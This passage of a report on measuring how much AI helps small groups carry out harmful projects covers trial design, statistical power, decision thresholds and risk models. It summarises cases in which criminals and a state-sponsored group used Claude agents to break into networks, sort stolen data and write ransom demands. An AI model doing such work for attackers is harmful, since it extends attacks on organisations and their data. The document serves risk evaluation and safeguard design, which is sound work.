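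A single combination chosen in advance would probably have done worse than the best of 12. Tang and colleagues also did not randomly withhold AI from any teams, so their study doesn't measure uplift. The challenges were separate puzzles, so team members could divide them up and work mostly independently. On a range, one person may start from the network access another has gained, and a misunderstanding between them can end the attack.

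*Tabletop exercises* test the decisions that connect the technical steps. Participants play members of an organisation, and a moderator tells them about events such as a supplier cancelling, a colleague resigning or an experiment failing. They decide what to do, and the moderator announces the consequences. These exercises are cheap and can cover months of imagined work in a day. An evaluator could give AI to half of the groups and compare how quickly groups with and without it notice problems, share information and change their plans.

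The results of a tabletop exercise depend on the moderator's judgement of what would work. If moderators expect AI to be useful, they may unintentionally let the groups with AI succeed more often. Using fixed rules to decide the consequences of each action, or not telling moderators which groups have AI, would reduce this bias. A tabletop exercise is also a poor test of technical skill, because a group can say it will repair a machine without showing that it can.

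### What real attacks show

Real crimes involve secrecy, resistance and fear of arrest, which exercises lack. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a single criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand ransoms. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies and healthcare providers. Claude Code helped the criminal break into networks, sort the stolen data and write ransom demands of between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could have the impact of a criminal team.

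The second case involved a larger organisation. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Fortune (2025) reported that the group tried to break into about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), human operators chose the targets, and groups of Claude agents carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work by themselves.

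If every step had taken people the same amount of time, staff who did only 10% to 20% of the steps could do five to ten times as much. But the steps that people kept, such as choosing targets, may be slower than the ones they delegated. The share of steps also doesn't measure quality, since the agents may have taken many steps that a skilled person would have skipped.

Neither case has a baseline. We don't know how many organisations the lone criminal would have attacked without AI, or how many people the state-sponsored group would have needed. Victims may not have paid the ransoms demanded, and "an entire criminal team" could mean three people or thirty. Anthropic also sees only people who use its own models, and reports only cases it has detected. If ten criminals succeeded in extorting many victims with AI, that would be a 10% success rate out of 100 who tried, but 0.1% out of 10,000.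 The cases show that such operations are possible with AI, but not how much AI adds to the chance of success.

Later cases suggest that this way of working has spread. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it describes, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The operators ranged from state services to lone individuals. One campaign targeted more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that single operators handled dozens of victims at once.

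Anthropic said that this work would have required teams of skilled people a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with its own August 2025 report, in which one person had already attacked 17 organisations. A better comparison would use police and court records to find how many victims criminal groups of known size attacked per month before they had AI agents. Those records also cover only people who were caught, but both sides of the comparison would at least share that limitation.

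### Whether AI agents count as members

The state-sponsored group had human operators and many agents, some of which directed the others. Counting every agent as a person would make this organisation look far larger than counting only the people, so any measure of output per member depends on whether agents count as members.

There is a good case for including groups of AI agents in these tests. Agents can divide a project, pass work to one another and check the results, which is what makes a set of people an organisation. Barres and colleagues write that some systems of agents now function as organisations, sometimes with few or no people. They cite the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face as an example of how OpenAI's agents can coordinate at scale. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the ability to orchestrate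 AI now distinguished high-risk actors from low-risk ones better than technical skill did.

Counting agents as if they were employees is misleading. An operator can start a hundred copies in a minute and stop them in the next, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If five reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, all five will miss a given error about once in 3,000 times. That rises to one time in five if the reviewers are copies that always miss the same errors.

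The practical answer is to treat agents as part of the organisation but report them separately from people. Suppose two groups each finish one project a month:

| | Group without AI | Group with AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 2 |
| Hours worked by people | 960 | 320 |
| Most agents running at once | 0 | 40 |
| Hours of agent running time | 0 | 3,000 |
| Cost of running the agents | $0 | $9,000 |
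| Projects per person | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Projects per member, counting agents | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The group with AI is three times as productive per person, but only a seventh as productive per member if AI agents count as members. Both figures are correct, but a security agency would care more about the first, because people are harder to recruit than AI agents and more likely to reveal the plan. A company deciding whether to buy the system would also want to know the cost. The evaluator should also record which decisions people made, since two people who approve every step do a different job from two who only choose the goal.

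Varying the number of people and the number of agents separately would show what each contributes. Researchers could give two people 0, 5 or 40 agents, then give 40 agents to one, two or six people. They should also run the agents with nobody in charge. If the agents do just as well alone, the people's skills hardly matter. Agents could also reduce the expertise a group needs by supplying specialist skills. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could take the first steps in using biological software.

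### Checking a stand-in

An evaluator can check a proxy task by comparing it with the harmful project stage by stage, starting with the skills people need. A proxy that requires only knowledge will overstate AI's effect on a project where most attempts fail for lack of practical skill. The proxy should also be hard at the same stages as the project, because a group gains little from help with a stage it would have passed anyway.

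The number of times people hand work to one another also matters. If each hand-off succeeds 95% of the time, a proxy with two hand-offs has a 90% chance of getting through them all, but a project with eight has only a 66% chance. If AI halves the failures at each hand-off, these figures rise to 95% and 82%. The proxy would show a gain of 5 percentage points when the real gain was 15. The proxy's hand-offs should also be of the same kind as the project's, since passing on a file is easier than passing on a skill, as people in past weapons programmes discovered.

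Trials can easily leave out secrecy because their participants have nothing to hide, but the need for secrecy can change how much AI helps a group. If each member has a 3% chance of giving a project away, a group of ten has a 26% chance of exposure and a group of two has a 6% chance. AI that lets two people do the work of ten would therefore help a secret group more than an open one, unless the AI provider notices what the group is doing. Researchers can simulate the need for secrecy without causing harm by asking groups to build an ordinary object while another team tries to identify it from their purchases and messages.

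Experts who did not design the proxy should each judge how well it matches before discussing it together. If they disagree about which stage is hardest, the evaluator can test several proxies instead of choosing one. Even if they agree, they may be wrong. Far fewer novices succeeded in Active Site's laboratory trial than forecasters had expected. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that results from short, well-defined tasks may not apply to long, collaborative ones. Experts can easily overlook such differences when the technical steps look alike.

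Results from other harmless tasks are a stronger check on a proxy than opinion. Vaccaro and colleagues propose mapping tasks by their features, then testing whether performance on the proxy predicts performance on similar tasks. They suggest that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on those tasks (an R² above 0.25) before it is used to draw conclusions about less similar ones.

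That is a low bar, because a proxy that explains exactly 25% of the variation reduces the typical prediction error by only about 13% compared with guessing the average every time (1 − √0.75). A proxy can also predict which groups will do well without predicting how much AI will help them, so researchers should test whether it predicts the gains too. For example, they could measure AI's effect on groups making one harmless protein, predict its effect on groups making a more difficult one, and then run the second trial to check the prediction.

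## Choosing a set of measures and comparing them with a threshold

A threshold usually applies to one figure, such as a group's chance of success, but AI can change a group in ways that this figure doesn't measure. With AI, a group may still have a 20% chance of success but need half as many people or a tenth of the money. Evaluators therefore need several measures. They also need to choose, in advance, a rule for turning uncertain results into a decision.

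### Eight measures

Researchers have already proposed or used five of these measures in some form. The other three are new here and combine ideas from earlier sections.

| Measure | Definition | How to measure it | How it can mislead | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | Share of similar organisations that reach the result in time | Randomise teams and count successes | Hides progress by teams that fall just short | Published |
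| Time to a result | Average time before success, counting unfinished teams up to the deadline | Follow every team from the start | An early lead may vanish at a later stage | Published |
| Smallest team | Fewest people with whom a set share of teams succeeds | Test teams of several sizes, with and without AI | Small teams may simply work longer hours | New |
| Rarest skill still needed | Scarcest skill without which success falls below a set rate | Remove one kind of specialist at a time | The proxy project may not need the scarcest skill | New |
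| Cost per success | Cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success | Record pay, materials and AI fees | AI prices fall quickly | New |
| Attempts at once | Number of attempts an organisation can run in parallel | Fix the budget and count attempts in progress | Attempts that rely on one model may fail together | Published, adapted |
| Recovery from failure | Share of setbacks after which a team gets back on course | Plant the same fault in every team's project | A team may carry on with a wrong result | Published |
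| Exposure to detection | Chance that outsiders notice the project before it finishes | Have another team look for signs of it | Depends on how hard the outsiders look | Published |

Researchers observe some of the published measures more directly than others. Hong and colleagues counted successes, days and attempts in a real laboratory. Novices with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones, so a test that timed only the first request would have recorded a gain of little value. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomised study in which people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers. Working with an AI agent helped them finish faster and recover better from obstacles, but the study had only five participants and no verified answers to check their work against.

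Estimates of detection so far rely mostly on judgement. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, specialists in terrorism and organised crime read each plan and estimated the chance that security forces would stop it at each stage.

The new measures provide information that a success rate alone does not. For example, AI might reduce the size of the smallest team that succeeds 40% of the time from five people to three. Or suppose an attempt costs £100,000 and succeeds 20% of the time without AI, but costs £110,000 and succeeds 40% of the time with it. The cost per success falls from £500,000 to £275,000, even though each attempt costs more.

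An evaluator should choose one main measure in advance, and the threshold usually determines which. For Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which concerns whether a model can replace a scarce specialist, the main measure should be the rarest skill. For OpenAI's threshold for removing limits on the scale of cyberattacks, it should be the number of attempts at once. If an evaluator instead tested all eight measures and reported whichever looked worst, an AI system with no effect would have about a 34% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level (1 − 0.95⁸, if the measures are independent).

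The main measure must also distinguish dangerous cases from others. The framework's experts checked whether the model's instructions reached expert level often enough to matter. The instructions did so for all four kinds of weapon, but the model materially improved people's plans for only one. The quality of the instructions was therefore a poor guide to how much the model helped.

### Forty teams and a threshold of two

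Suppose an AI company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubles a small group's chance of completing a certain kind of engineering project. In a test that uses a harmless project as a proxy, 40 teams of five people have eight weeks to build a working air-quality monitor. Twenty randomly chosen teams get the model, and 8 of them succeed. The other 20 have only the internet, and 3 of them succeed.

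The success rates are 40% and 15%, so the uplift ratio is 2.7, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 8.6. The difference is 25 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to 52. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.16, well above the usual limit of 0.05, so the company could truthfully announce that it had found no significant difference.

That announcement would give no reason to think the model is safe. The data are consistent with a model that slightly hinders teams and with one that makes them eight times as likely to succeed, and the best estimate is above the threshold. The trial was also too small to reliably detect a doubling. If AI raised the success rate from 15% to 30%, a trial of this size would have at most a one-in-five chance of producing a significant result. It could reliably detect only a rise to about 54%, or 3.6 times the baseline.

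Real trials have the same problem. The main result of the Active Site trial was a ratio of 0.79, but Hong and colleagues give an interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial did not rule out a doubling either.

Published guidelines would treat the forty-team result very differently. Under the rule in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*, the gain easily exceeds 10% of the scale but isn't statistically significant, so it would not count as material. The framework also corrects for the number of comparisons, so with 25 comparisons, each would need a p-value below 0.002. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for any new claim about AI's effects, because false positives would set a bad precedent in a young field.

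Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want trials with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern, and lenient corrections for multiple comparisons. They would also require an equivalence test, which the forty-team result would fail, before anyone claims that a model is safe.

To have a 95% chance of detecting a rise in success from 15% to 30% at the usual 0.05 significance threshold, a trial would need about 195 teams in each arm. It would need about 200 to meet the 0.005 threshold with the usual 80% chance of detection. A scientist who wants to publish the claim that AI doubles success should use the 0.005 threshold. A company deciding whether to release a model should follow Vaccaro and colleagues and aim for a 95% chance of detection, because its worst mistake would be to miss a real effect.

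After their pilot in a real laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's work instead of testing whether uplift occurred, partly because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. A description is more useful for designing safeguards. But companies' own policies tie safeguards to thresholds, so somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed one.

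### What stage results and a repeat trial would add

The company also recorded how far each team got.

| Stage | Teams that passed with AI | Teams that passed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design the monitor | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Obtain and test the parts | 16 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Make the parts work together | 12 of 16 | 5 of 15 |
| Pass an independent test | 8 of 12 | 3 of 5 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the third stage, which 75% of teams with AI passed, compared with 33% of teams without it (p = 0.03). This result is only suggestive. One of four stages will often look impressive by chance, and a simple correction for testing four stages raises the p-value to 0.13. Among the teams that reached the third stage, those with AI may also have differed in skill from those without it, since the lottery balanced the two groups only at the start.

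The stage results still help with the decision. If getting the parts to work together is also the hardest stage of the harmful project, the model may help even more with that project than with the proxy. If the main obstacle is obtaining materials, the model would probably help much less.

They also suggest a cheaper second trial, in which every team starts at the third stage with working parts. If the true rates are 75% and 33%, about 20 teams in each arm would be enough. But the stage that looks best in a small trial usually looks better than it is, so the true rates may be closer together. If they are 65% and 40%, the trial would need about 60 teams in each arm.

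If the company repeated the trial with another forty teams and got exactly the same result, the combined interval would run from 1.2 to 6.1. That would be good evidence that AI helps, but not that it doubles the chance of success. At the same success rates, the company would need about 665 teams in total to raise the bottom of the interval above 2.

Trials of this size are also slow compared with model releases. As METR acknowledges, its plan for twice-yearly trials works only if companies can still tighten a model's safeguards after its release. They can do this for a model that stays on their own servers, but they can't take back copies of a model whose weights anyone can download. METR also advises companies to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building them can take months.

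Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. Researchers would then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a limit. The idea is sensible, but there are too few trials to fit the formula well. Their review lists nine public evaluations on harmful tasks, and four of those don't report an uplift ratio.

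The other common objection is cost. At Active Site's cost per participant, a trial with forty teams of five would cost about $2.5 million, and one with 665 teams about $41 million. METR replies that most of the cost is fixed, that companies could pool their money, and that skilled staff to run trials are scarcer than funds. The developers of the most advanced models can afford $2.5 million. The objection is stronger for the larger trial, so companies need a way to decide without running one.

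### Deciding before the answer is certain

A simple rule compares the costs of the two possible mistakes. The company should add safeguards if:

P × M > (1 − P) × F

P is the chance that the true effect exceeds the threshold, M is the loss from missing a dangerous model, and F is the loss from adding unnecessary safeguards. If M is ten times F, the company should add safeguards whenever P is above 1/11, or about 9%.

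Given the forty-team result, someone with no other information about the model would put P at roughly 68%. The company should then add safeguards even if both mistakes are equally bad. People using this rule will still disagree about how bad each mistake is (M and F), but they can argue about that before the trial, when nobody knows which answer would suit them.

A company could instead compare the lower or upper limit of the interval with the threshold. If it adds safeguards only when the lower limit is above 2, it can avoid them by running small trials, which produce wide intervals. If it adds safeguards unless the upper limit is below 2, it has to run a large trial to avoid them. The second rule is better for a serious risk, though it will often lead to unnecessary safeguards.

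*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes industries that set two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and companies must reduce a risk between the two as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI company could take a similar middle course when the evidence is unclear. It could add temporary safeguards, such as offering the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, and set a date for the next test.

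Few companies have committed to anything so definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also want thresholds to include a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

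### When trials, models and records disagree

Companies usually have other evidence besides a trial. Suppose this company also has a bottleneck model and records from engineering firms. The model predicts that AI will multiply the group's chance of success by 1.5. In the records, the share of projects finished on time rose by a factor of 1.2 after the firms adopted AI.

A standard way to combine such estimates is to average their logarithms, weighting each by 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so that more precise estimates count more. Here the result is badly misleading. The records get 17 times the weight of the trial because they cover many projects, but they describe ordinary firms, and the threshold concerns a determined group.

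The company should first allow for the mismatch between each kind of evidence and the claim. Suppose its experts think this mismatch could make the estimate from the trial wrong by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction, the one from the model by up to 2 and the one from the records by up to 2.5. Adding this uncertainty to the statistical error changes the result considerably.

| Evidence | Estimated ratio | 95% interval, statistical error only | 95% interval, allowing for mismatch |
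|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 2.7 | 0.8 to 8.6 | 0.8 to 9.2 |
| Bottleneck model | 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.5 | 0.6 to 3.5 |
| Records | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.1 |
| Combined | 1.3, or 1.6 allowing for mismatch | 1.0 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| Chance that the ratio is above 2 | | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 5 |

The chance that the model at least doubles success has fallen from 68%, based on the trial alone, to about 20%. If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as a false alarm, 20% is well above the 9% limit, so the company should add safeguards and run the cheaper trial of the third stage. If it is only three times as bad, the limit is 25%, and the company could release the model without the extra safeguards.

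The mismatch factors are guesses, so several experts should choose them separately before they see the results. The calculation also assumes that the three kinds of evidence are independent. If the company built its bottleneck model from the same firms' records, it would count those records twice.

Averaging also can't replace finding out why the sources disagree. Here the model may have assumed that AI speeds up design but not the joining of parts, where the trial found most of the gain. Correcting that assumption might bring the model's prediction much closer to the trial's result.

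### From a success rate to a risk

To turn a success rate into a risk, an evaluator can use the four factors in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*:

expected harm per year = number of groups × attempts per group per year × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

Suppose 30 groups could attempt the harmful version of the engineering project, and each tries once every ten years on average. That makes three attempts a year. If 2% of attempts succeed without AI, there will be an average of 0.06 successes a year, or about one every 17 years.

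Nobody knows how the proxy result carries over to a harder project, so the estimated chance of success with AI depends on the assumption used. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 2.7, as it did in the trial, the chance rises from 2% to about 5%. If AI multiplies the odds (successes divided by failures) by the same factor as in the trial, the chance rises to 7%. If AI adds 25 percentage points, as it did in the trial, the chance rises to 27%. The last figure is hard to believe for such a difficult project, but an evaluator should still state which assumption the risk estimate uses.

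If the trial's ratio of 2.7 holds outside the trial, the expected number of successes rises to 0.16 a year. If AI also makes the project feasible for 15 more groups, the expected number rises to 0.24, and the risk is four times as high as before. A trial can't detect this increase in the number of groups, because the researchers choose how many teams take part.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to carry uncertainty through such a calculation. Experts give a range for each factor, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a range for the total. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* applies this to nine kinds of cyberattack, and its estimates suggest that the AI of late 2025 increased the risk from seven of them. Human experts assessed only one of the nine kinds. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers,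 than about chances of success, and their estimates of the increase in risk were much larger than those from a language model simulating experts. The paper recommends against basing decisions on its exact numbers.

Because of this kind of uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, which are easier to test. In the example, suppose society will accept no more than one success every ten years. With three attempts a year, each attempt's chance of success must stay below 3.3%, so the company's threshold should be a ratio of about 1.7 instead of 2. With 45 groups, the threshold should be about 1.1. A doubling, though convenient, may be too lax when many groups are trying.

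Some people object that these calculations ignore defenders, who also gain from AI. An evaluator can respond by varying what each side gets. On a cyber range, suppose attackers succeed in these shares of attempts:

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 20% | 10% |
| Attackers with AI | 40% | 25% |

AI raises the attackers' success rate from 20% to 40% if only they have it, but to 25% if both sides do. This difference is a fair objection to risk estimates that hold defences constant, such as the one in *Toward Quantitative Modeling*. But it doesn't justify using only the 25% figure, because an attacker can start using a new model in a day, while thousands of organisations may take months to improve their defences. The delay could be even longer in biology, where defences such as vaccines take time to make and distribute. An evaluator should therefore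 report all four figures and estimate how long each situation will last.

### A reporting form

A decision-maker should be able to see the claim, the result and the main doubts on one page. This form uses the forty-team example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Access to the model at least doubles a five-person group's chance of completing the project in eight weeks |
| Threshold | A ratio of 2, set by the company before the trial |
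| AI system | Named version, safety filters off |
| Baseline | The internet without AI, with the same time and budget |
| Participants | 200 engineering graduates, all with a day's training in using AI |
| Assignment | Whole teams, by lottery |
| Main measure, chosen in advance | Share of teams whose monitor passed an independent test |
| Result | 8 of 20 against 3 of 20; ratio 2.7 (0.8 to 8.6); difference 25 points (−2 to 52) |
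| Smallest effect the trial could reliably detect | A ratio of about 3.6 |
| Results by stage | Most of the gain came from making the parts work together |
| Parts of the harmful project left out | Secrecy, recruitment and restricted materials |
| Other evidence | Bottleneck model 1.5; firms' records 1.2 |
| Chance that the effect exceeds the threshold | 68% from the trial alone; about 20% with all evidence |
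| Decision rule, chosen in advance | Add safeguards if that chance is above 9% |
| Decision | Add safeguards now; test the third stage within three months |
| Funding and access | The company paid; an outside evaluator checked the raw data |
| Information withheld | Details of the harmful project and the reasons for choosing this proxy |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, reports that many of the specialists interviewed said participants often use AI less than researchers expect. Most thought participants should have some training, or already know the tools, if the aim is to find the most a model can do.

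The last entry reflects the objection that uplift studies may reveal dangerous information, such as which step of a harmful project AI makes easier. Researchers can reduce this danger by publishing totals and methods without the plans. Before the Active Site researchers published their trial, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and authorised publication. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to keep secure registers, where independent reviewers could check a study's design before the study begins.

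These measures largely deal with the danger to the public, but they make it harder for outsiders to check the result, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. An independent evaluator with full access can partly make up for this. The evaluator's independence matters. The 166 experts surveyed in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) generally agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how companies set and test thresholds. Most also thought that a company should disclose publicly when it crosses a threshold.

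### Questions for judging someone else's claim

1. Does the claim specify the organisations, the outcome, the size of the change, the baseline and the period? *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats a claim that can't be put in this form as a likely sign of overreach.
2. Did the evaluators choose the main measure and the decision rule before they saw the results, and is there a dated record of this?
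3. Does the threshold concern a group when the evidence comes from individuals?
4. What were the two success rates behind the ratio, and how many teams produced them?
5. If the evaluators found no significant difference, how large an effect do their data still allow?
6. Did participants know how to use the AI, and were its safety filters off?
7. Did anyone in the comparison group use AI anyway?
8. Which parts of the real project did the test leave out, and would AI help more or less with those?
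9. If other evidence points the other way, do the evaluators explain why?
10. How many groups does the risk estimate assume, and who chose that number?
11. Who paid for the work, who could remove parts of the report, and has anyone independent seen the raw data?
12. What result would have led to a different decision? If there is none, the decision didn't depend on the test.
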